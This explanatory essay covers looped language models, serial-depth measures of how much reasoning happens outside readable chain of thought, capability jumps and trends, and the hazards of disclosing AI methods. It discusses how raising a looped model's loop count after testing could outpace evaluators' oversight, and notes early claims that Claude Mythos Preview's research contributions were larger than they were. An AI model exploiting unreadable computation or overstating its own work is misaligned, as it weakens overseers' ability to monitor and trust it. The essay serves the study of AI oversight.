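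Nobody seems to have followed this with a much larger model that runs dozens of loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights that run four loops. Their developers trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens and report that the models match ordinary ones with up to 12 billion weights on a wide range of tests. The developers' controlled experiments suggested that the advantage came from using knowledge better, not from storing more of it, which agrees with the memorisation results above.

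A model with fewer loops can still be deeper, so an outsider can learn little from a loop count without knowing how many layers are in the loop. The larger Ouro model has 48 layers, according to Raschka, so four passes put 192 layers in sequence. The model that Geiping and colleagues trained has only 132 at 32 loops.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) gives a rough idea of how performance grows with depth. Its experiments used four-layer models looped 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 times. Accuracy fitted the formula α × log(D) + β, where D is the total number of layers applied in sequence, and α and β are constants estimated from the results. Under this formula, every doubling of depth adds the same number of points, so going from two passes to four helps as much as going from four to eight, with half as many added passes. On basic reasoning tasks, depth from looping was 1.19 times as effective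 as depth from additional layers. But the researchers trained a separate model for each loop count, so the formula estimates the gain from training a deeper looped model. It can't be used to predict what happens when someone trains a model at two passes and then runs it at four.

Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third improved the model too little to justify the extra compute, and more passes slowed training and made it less stable. *SMELT* (2026), which Raschka also summarises, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same compute per token, number of weights and cache size. Running the middle half of the layers twice saved between about 7% and 18% of the training compute needed to reach the same quality of prediction. This saving is useful but small compared with many of the compute-equivalent gains from post-training.

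*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, describes Loopie (2026) as the largest looped model so far, with two loops and 20 billion weights, of which about 2 billion are active for any one token. The post also cites experiments by Fu and colleagues (2026) on models with 318 million weights. Plain looped transformers got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could train at up to 12. Running a model at more loops than it had trained with gave unpredictable results. These details may be unreliable, because the post's author had an AI model write the literature summary and had not read most of the papers. The general pattern fits the "overthinking" that other researchers have found when networks run for too many iterations.

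Developers' preference for two to four loops is good evidence of which designs are economical when a company has to pay for the whole training run, but weaker evidence of what a finished model could do. A third pass might be worth its cost on a few very difficult problems even if it isn't across billions of everyday requests.

### Counting steps between readable tokens

Counting layers is a poor way to compare model designs, because researchers don't agree on what counts as a layer and some layers perform more sequential steps than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculation a model can carry out between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer that writes a chain of thought, the interpretable points are the tokens.

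Depth here means the length of the longest path through a model's computation, after the computation is broken down into operations that take at most two numbers each. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the length. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, with four sums in the first step, two in the second and one in the third. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so a very wide model is only slightly deeper than a narrow one with the same number of layers.

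Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit matters because a giant table of answers to every possible input would be very shallow. Finding the best circuit is generally impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

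Their figures for different designs depend on what counts as interpretable, which they acknowledge is a matter of judgement. Redwood Research's version, NLS depth, has a stricter rule. A point in the calculation counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. The developer must also not have added outputs without such meaning, or modified the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data. COCONUT's hidden lists fail this test, so COCONUT's depth is the depth of one forward pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps.

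Anyone who knows a model's design, training recipe and settings can work out its NLS depth before training begins. This also means that NLS depth doesn't measure whether the chain of thought is legible. If ordinary reinforcement learning gradually turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth would stay the same.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

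The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the context length is the number of tokens the model can process at once. Each layer computes six long sums, one after another. Three run over the model's width, and one runs over the inner width of the feed-forward network, which is usually four times as large. Together these four take 4⌈log₂ width⌉ + 2 steps. A sum inside the attention mechanism covers about 128 numbers, which takes 7 steps, and another covers all the tokens in the context. The remaining operations take about 8 steps, so the 17 in the formula is 2 + 7 + 8.

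For the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives a depth of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. This is close to the 1,954 from Redwood Research's detailed calculation. Both are less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model, largely because the two methods allow different basic operations. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

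### The sixty-layer model at two and four passes

Suppose the fictional company's model has a width of 16,384 (2¹⁴) and a context of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens. Each layer then takes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps, so the NLS depth is 120 × 93 = 11,160 at two passes and 240 × 93 = 22,320 at four.

Redwood Research found no open-source chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000. The fictional model was well below that figure when the evaluators tested it. Three passes would have kept it just below, at 16,740, but four take it about 31% above. Context length hardly affects whether four passes exceed 17,000. Many modern models use forms of attention that add less depth for long contexts, but even without the 20 steps for context, four passes would come to 17,520.

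The fictional engineers doubled their model's depth in a short fine-tuning run, a change that would normally take years. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary models has been growing by about 22% a year, or doubling every three to four years. This estimate is rough because it combines the growth in training compute with the observed relation between a model's size and its depth.

The ceiling of 17,000 steps describes existing models and has no special significance for safety. Redwood Research says closed models could be deeper, although it would be surprised to find one at more than twice that depth. Its measure also has known flaws. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model, gets 12,200 steps from a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which uses no learned weights and clearly can't do any reasoning. Crossing 17,000 is therefore not proof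 of danger, but it is more meaningful when it results from repeated use of the whole model than from a rescaling routine.

Researchers also disagree about how much depth matters. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger that a model still relies mainly on text if it never takes more than 100,000 serial operations without writing something readable. By his count, GPT-3 uses about 400. Both methods give a higher figure for the smallest Gemma model, even though it is far smaller than GPT-3, so his threshold can't be compared directly with NLS figures. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objects to relying on limits of this kind. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth guarantees very little unless it is very low. If he is right, both 11,160 and 22,320 may be too high to rule out much,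 and the useful information is how performance changes between them.

### Is the loop count a dial?

Reports that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra led Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to raise the possibility of a "dial". A company could train a looped model, release it at a low loop count, and turn the count up later. The company could accurately disclose the model's depth at release while revealing little about what the model could become. Greenblatt asked whether there was a readily available way, including tiny amounts of fine-tuning, to run such a model at much greater depth with a matching gain in performance.

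Whoever runs the model that Geiping and colleagues trained can choose 4, 8 or 32 loops without further training, and its scores rise a great deal over part of that range. But the researchers prepared the model for this by varying the loop count throughout pre-training. Its good results at 64 loops are weaker evidence than they seem that it can work beyond its training range. The forum post describes the model as trained on up to 32 loops, but 32 was the average, and under the paper's sampling formula roughly one draw in twenty would have been above 64.

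So a developer that varies the loop count during training can later change it within roughly the same range. If the fictional company had trained its model with anywhere from one to six passes and sold it at two, moving to four would only require changing a setting. If it had trained the model only with two, Fu and colleagues' reported results suggest that performance could easily get worse at four. The short fine-tuning run is supposed to fix that, but none of the experiments described here tests whether a short run is enough to take a large model from two useful passes to four. Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary one, but converting an ordinary model is harder than adding passes to the fictional model, which can already use a second pass.

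Going from two passes to four roughly doubles the calculation per token and, if each pass has its own cache, the cache memory. The company could instead use that compute for a longer chain of thought. Geiping and colleagues say that looping and written reasoning still need to be compared precisely at equal compute. Companies will have little reason to add many loops if written reasoning turns out to be the better use of compute, but competition could push the number of loops up quickly if extra loops work better on some valuable kinds of problem.

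A common objection is that looping makes a model no more opaque than adding ordinary layers would. The forum post credits a writer called thebes with the argument that depth matters much more for monitoring than architecture does, and that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The post's author agrees, and suspects the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor because reusing weights limits what it can compute. The two models also have the same NLS depth. Similarly, the fictional model at two passes has the same NLS depth as an ordinary 120-layer model of the same width and context.

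This seems right for a model at a fixed setting, and it is a good reason not to treat the word "looped" as an alarm in itself. But the author still worries more about looped models, and explains why in the comments. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, which makes pre-training slower and more expensive, and the depth is then fixed. A developer with a looped model can do most of the training at a low loop count and try more depth afterwards. An evaluator who has tested an ordinary 120-layer model doesn't need to ask what it would do with 240 layers, because that would be a different model. But the company can try running a sixty-layer looped model at a depth of 240 layers with the weights it already has.

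## Do large jumps in capability come without warning?

Much of the concern about hidden capability changes assumes that AI models sometimes improve in large jumps that nobody predicted. Jumps on particular tests are easy to find, but it is harder to say how many were surprises. This is partly because scores on one test can jump while overall progress stays fairly regular, and partly because a developer sees its own results before anyone else does.

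### Emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it, large ones have it, and the models in between show little sign of it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects several examples. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion weights all scored under 30%. The largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

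Large jumps in capability can happen even though a model's overall error falls smoothly with scale. Any single task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is much easier to forecast than a particular day. They worry that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, with no sign of them in the smaller models a developer tested first.

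Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). Its accuracy per step could therefore rise from near zero to 0.5 with almost no change in its score. At 0.8 per step, it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 0.95, it does so 60% of the time.

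The same reasoning makes the GPT-3 result look much less abrupt. If the answer to an addition problem has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, a score of 1% means about 22% accuracy per digit, 8% means 43%, and 80% means 93%. These figures are rough because digits are not really independent (a mistake in carrying affects the next column), but accuracy per digit still rises more gradually than the score. The jump also looks steep because the graph has so few points. The model with 175 billion weights is more than 13 times as large as the one with 13 billion.

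This reply convincingly explains where many of the jumps come from, but the jumps can still be harmful. An attack on a computer network usually needs all its steps to work, and an attacker who succeeds 60% of the time is a much bigger problem than one who succeeds 11% of the time. The reply does suggest how evaluators can get some warning. If they score each step separately, they can see the improvement before the whole attack starts to work.

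That only helps if the evaluator knows which task to break into steps, because a scoring rule can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a video game built on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, so a product that seemed to have one narrow use gave them access to the whole range of GPT-3's abilities.

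The evaluator also has to test the right configuration. When the looped model that Geiping and colleagues trained was run with only one loop, almost none of its later improvement showed up on the same school science test. Most of the emergence debate concerned families of models that differed mainly in size, so someone could at least examine the smaller ones, but there may be no such family for a new kind of post-training.

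### A leap on one test and a steady line across many

When ARC Prize released its ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the neutral Standard harness, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports. The better-known score of 99.9% came from a different harness, so it shouldn't be used to compare results over time. ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change" in a comment for OpenAI's announcement.

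The Epoch Capabilities Index shows much steadier progress. It combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra 13 months later, the rate was about 15 points a year.

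Epoch AI fitted its line to models released up to June 2026. Extended to Astra's launch on 3 September, the line reaches 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162 to 171. Lee puts Astra's actual score at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Despite its leap on ARC-AGI-3, Astra was therefore almost exactly as capable overall as the line would have predicted in June.

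These results are compatible because of the way benchmark scores behave. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, model the score of a model on a benchmark as:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as models get better. The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat when the benchmark is much too hard for the model, steep around C = D, where the score is 50%, and flat again when the benchmark is too easy.

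Take an invented benchmark with D = 160 and α = 0.5, and suppose capability rises by exactly 15 points a year.

| Months from start | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1% |
| 4 | 155 | 8% |
| 8 | 160 | 50% |
| 12 | 165 | 92% |
| 16 | 170 | 99% |

The score rises by 84 points between months 4 and 12, although progress in capability never speeds up. Someone who watched only this benchmark would wrongly conclude that capability had jumped and then leveled off.

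Whether this accounts for all of the climb on ARC-AGI-3 is less clear. The best score on the Epoch index rose only 7 or 8 points between March and September, so the curve for ARC-AGI-3 would have to be steeper than the invented one. Astra could also be unusually good at such games. We can't tell these explanations apart using a single capability number, because it leaves out how models of the same overall strength differ.

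Researchers could perhaps have predicted the climb in March, but probably not its timing. To place a benchmark on the curve, they need models that score somewhere in the steep part. If every model scores close to zero, they have little idea how far away the steep part is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If so, scores on those benchmarks would climb sooner than expected.

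The overall index is steady partly because it is an average, so it can hide a jump in a single area. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Epoch AI also built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. A steady overall index would offer little reassurance to a regulator concerned mainly with hacking if the next model were also seven months ahead in that area.

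### The forecasts that reasoning models broke

The steady trend since 2024 began with a jump. In June 2024, the best model on the index was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, and o1-mini scored 136.6, followed by the full o1 at 142.7 in December. Epoch AI estimates progress among models without reasoning training at about 6 points a year, so the gain over those six months equaled roughly two years of improvement at that rate.

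A rise across the whole index is better evidence of a real jump than a rise on any single benchmark, since an S-curve on one test can't explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the rise using the index and three other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each one predicted the months that followed. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

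The fourth measure, based on an unusual set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI says recent training has not focused on working under those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. The three measures that showed acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The jump may have been smaller in other kinds of work.

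Ho and colleagues extended the trend in best scores from the start of September 2024, and the resulting forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They chose that date as the least favourable for the forecast because it fell just before reasoning models appeared. On their scale, capability rose by about 0.35 units a year before a break in spring 2024 and by about 0.69 units a year afterwards.

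An error in the estimated rate of progress has little effect on a forecast at first, but the effect grows over time. Extending the index's line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The shortfall of 19 points is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025). Even this comparison favors the forecaster, because the line includes models from as late as February 2025.

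Forecasts made after the break have held up better so far. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated progress at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the index's scale, that is roughly 13 points a year, with an interval of about 11 to 16. The actual rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 15 points a year, a little above the central estimate but within the interval.

Trend lines have worked reasonably well while developers kept using broadly the same methods, and badly when the methods changed. Ho and colleagues make the same point about their own forecast, which doesn't account for what drives the trend. This limits how well trends can warn of hidden capability changes, since such a change often consists of a new method. A trend can still show afterwards that something unusual has happened.

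### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wanted to know whether its models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was responsible. It adapted the Epoch index by adding its private benchmarks, then drew one line through its best models up to a chosen point and another through those after it. The ratio of the two slopes measures how much progress sped up.

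The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models marked the break. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend. The model's score was very uncertain, mainly because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score. The second line was also fitted to a handful of models at most. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

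Public scores give some independent support. Anthropic's models gained 20 points on the public index from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 14 a year. They gained another 12.5 points in the under seven months to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 23 a year. But Anthropic was about 3 points behind the best model at the start of that second period and narrowly in the lead at the end. Some of its acceleration was therefore Anthropic catching up, and the field as a whole stayed close to its trend line.

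Anthropic is more guarded about the cause in the system card. It attributes the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because "the details of the advance are research-sensitive". It gave outside reviewers more detail.

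It offers three other reasons to doubt that AI had doubled the pace of progress. First, the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI assistance would have come from earlier models. Second, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but research also depends on compute for large experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Third, when staff looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, they found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

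The interviews are weaker evidence than they might seem, because researchers have some reason to credit themselves and readers can't check their account. The argument about timing is stronger, but it also means the system card can't rule out that Mythos Preview will contribute more to what Anthropic builds next. An outside test hints at what that contribution could be. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same work. However, the task had a clear, fast way to check results, which much AI research lacks.

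Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Readers of the system card learn that people at the company made at least one advance important enough to keep secret, but not whether it requires a large new training run or whether someone could apply it with little compute to a model already in use. That difference matters more for hidden capability changes than whether a person or an AI had the idea.

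### Who was surprised?

A jump that nobody predicted looks much the same from outside as one that only the developer knew about. In both cases, a new model or setting gets a score that existing trends gave no reason to expect, and outsiders can't tell from the score alone how long the developer had known.

Three-digit addition is a plausible example of the first kind. Two years after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported the result, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that it was still unclear when or why such abilities appear. The reasoning models are probably closer to the second kind. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length because it expected better answers, but an outsider extending the trend in early September 2024 would not have accounted for the new method. OpenAI may not have known in advance how large the gain would be.

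Mythos Preview fits the second kind more clearly, at least in terms of its cause. Anthropic could name the research behind the gains and interview the people who did it, while the public got a slope ratio and a statement that the details were sensitive. The mathematics model that OpenAI announced in 2025 but kept back for months is another example. OpenAI had already seen the result, and the uncertainty was about what the public would get to use and when.

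Even a laboratory's own staff may not foresee a jump in capability. They have a head start because they can measure a model during training and compare it with versions they have never released, but they can still misread what they find, as the early claims about Mythos Preview's research show. While preparing the system card, Anthropic also found a bug in its own evaluations. Its software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could use a million, as Claude Opus 4.6 could. The company re-ran its tests of that model, updated the scores, and found that its earlier safety decisions still stood.

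## Why is it hard to disclose the method?

Anthropic said little about the research behind Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the details sensitive. A company can usually announce that a model has improved, and by how much, without revealing much about the method. Explaining the method is riskier because it may help others build the same capability.

This kind of problem is usually called an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term doesn't imply that the information should be kept secret, and Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. He does not try to measure how common or serious such harms are.

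### Recipes, ideas and attention

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for information that is dangerous because of its detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who learns which ones worry experts has far less searching to do.

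All of these could arise with the fictional company's sixty-layer model. The full recipe would include the training examples, the learning rate and whatever stops the third and fourth passes from making the answers worse. An engineer with a similar model could follow it. The bare idea is that a short fine-tuning run can teach a looped model to use more passes than it trained with. A competent team that heard only this would have to work out the details and might fail, but it would know what to try. Looped transformers are already publicly known, but news that a leading company had made one work at scale would probably lead other companies to give testing them a higher priority.

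A company can protect a recipe by leaving out the details, but this doesn't protect an idea, because any honest explanation of the method contains it. Even after the company removes everything technical, the attention hazard can remain, because rivals who read "We found a cheap change that greatly improved our model" learn that such a change exists and can look for it.

Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can make it more likely that others will succeed in copying it. Suppose a research team thinks an approach has a 10% chance of working. A proper trial would cost $20 million, and success would be worth $100 million. The expected benefit is only $10 million, so the team doesn't run the trial. Then a rival announces that it has made the approach work, but reveals nothing about how. The team raises its estimate to 60%, which raises the expected benefit to $60 million, so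 it runs the trial.

Trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable and put more effort into finding it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method. But the announcement said that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text, and gave competitive advantage as one reason. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld the data but released the idea and drew a great deal of attention to it.

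DeepSeek's R1 paper, which contains a detailed recipe, is dated 22 January 2025, a little over four months later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. It contrasts this with a subtle training trick, which may leave no obvious sign.

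The timing suggests that news of o1 helped DeepSeek, but it doesn't prove it. DeepSeek may have been working on similar methods before September. Some of the groundwork was public, including step-by-step prompting and a 2021 paper on training models to check solutions to math problems. We can't know how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1. If it already had such a project, o1's release would still have given it good reason to add compute. If o1 didn't help DeepSeek, that would show how quickly others can find a method independently. Either way, withholding the details protected OpenAI's lead for only a few months.

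DeepSeek was unusually well placed to catch up, so four months is not a good general estimate of how long a secret lasts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The often-cited figure of $5.6 million is what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, and it excludes earlier research and experiments. A team with less hardware or experience might have heard the same news and made no progress until DeepSeek published its method.

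### Who gains more from publication?

Both attackers and defenders read published research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and partly on whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone".

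Each part of a publication is most useful to groups that are able to use it but not to produce it themselves. A scientific insight most helps highly capable groups that came close to finding it. Code helps less capable groups, since the strongest ones could write it after reading the paper. Trained weights help groups that can't afford the training.

Defenders, like attackers, benefit from a disclosure only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. They also need an effective defence and a way to spread it. Publishing software flaws often improves security because defenders usually have both. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help. Security researchers therefore tend to publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's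 maker time to fix them.

In some other fields, disclosure does less to help defenders. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and completely effective fix short of replacing the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Knowledge about nuclear weapons favours attackers even more, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a bomb.

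Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are hard to defend against because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and interrupting genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This doesn't settle whether to publish, because they leave out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

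A general method for making models stronger is harder to assess than any of these examples because it has no particular misuse. The same fine-tuning run might improve a model's mathematics, its medical advice and its ability to break into computers. Publishing the method doesn't expose a flaw that someone could fix, so defenders benefit mainly by using the method themselves, for example to find weaknesses in a bank's software before criminals do. This could work well for software, where repairs spread quickly, but badly for biology, where a vaccine may take years or never arrive. Anyone deciding whether to publish would have to add up the effects across every area, including some that nobody has thought of.

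The balance also depends on what someone needs to apply the method. If it works only in an enormous pre-training run, the first to benefit are rival companies and governments with the necessary hardware. A method that needs little computing power and works on openly available models could help thousands of people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that methods used after pre-training may deserve particular attention because small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen public models. The fictional company's recipe falls between these cases, because the fine-tuning needs little computing power but helps only someone who already has a capable looped model.

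The worry about rival companies is more that they would use the method carelessly than that they would use it to attack someone. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the best defence against careless use may be to fix the technology itself. Other researchers can do this once the method is published, so disclosure has a benefit here that it lacks when the danger comes from a determined criminal.

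Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject some researchers' argument that publishing does little harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Their rule makes sense for a field that can agree on norms, since otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. It is less persuasive for a single company whose competitors do not intend to follow it. Withholding a method that others are about to publish hinders safety researchers somewhat and may delay misuse by only a few weeks.

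### One person out of twenty

A group can fail to keep a secret even if nearly everyone in it judges correctly that publishing would do harm. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider cases in which any one member of a group can act alone. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

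P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose 20 people know a method and each has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that someone publishes is about 64%. That chance rises quickly with the size of the group.

| People who know the method | 1% chance each | 5% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
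| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |

Each person in this model wants to do good and honestly estimates whether publishing would help, but the estimates contain random errors. The person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who publishes, so the group's behaviour depends on its most optimistic member, even if the average view is sensible. The same reasoning applies to companies. If five of them discover a method independently and each has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 67%.

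The 5% is an illustration, and assuming independence probably makes the 64% too high. Colleagues see much of the same evidence and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 people always reached the same decision, the chance of publication would still be 5%. For a real group, the chance is likely between 5% and 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision first, although the discussion might itself spread the dangerous information. They could demand stronger evidence before acting, and still stronger evidence if the group is larger. They could also accept the decision of the group or a suitable institution, even if they still disagree with it.

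This principle clearly does harm when the group is wrong. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it because they believed secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing it was a mistake. In a later version of their argument, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), they concede that the historical record does not support the principle, as a reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out.

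The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Employees of an AI company may own shares in it or fear losing their jobs, so the silence of 19 of them is poor evidence that silence is best. An employee who believes that the company has hidden a dangerous improvement shouldn't defer to her colleagues just because they are silent. She can tell a regulator in confidence instead of publishing the method. That would leave the decision to an institution, which is one of the solutions Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

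The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, because one overly pessimistic person can block an action that needs everyone's consent. A company that lets its lawyers, its security team and its research managers each veto a disclosure will probably disclose too little, even if all of them are honest.

### What it takes to keep a method secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026 as a companion to RAND's earlier work on protecting model weights. They use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight can concern pre-training (such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data), post-training (such as a form of reinforcement learning), or how a model runs (including harnesses and methods for making a model faster). The definition excludes the weights, the raw data and anything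 already generally known.

Weights are easier to guard than insights because they are large files that a company can keep on a few secure servers. An insight may exist in code, in internal documents, in chat messages and in the heads of everyone who works with it. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others, including some valuable ones, can be explained aloud in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism in transformers could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

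A thief with stolen weights and suitable hardware can run the model immediately, but has only that model. A stolen insight can improve several generations of models, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these could still sell the insight to someone who has them. For example, someone who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published could have made every later language model they trained much easier to use.

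Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which insights can leak. They took 38 from the earlier work on weights. The other six include careless or disloyal former employees, people who draw secrets out of staff in conversation, and someone reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference or social event. The experts also thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems. Newer worries include coding assistants that can search a company's whole codebase and may show employees work they aren't allowed to see.

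The study sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger adversary than the one before. Each level builds on the measures in the levels below it and on the corresponding protection for model weights.

| Level | Adversary | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff, protection for whistleblowers |
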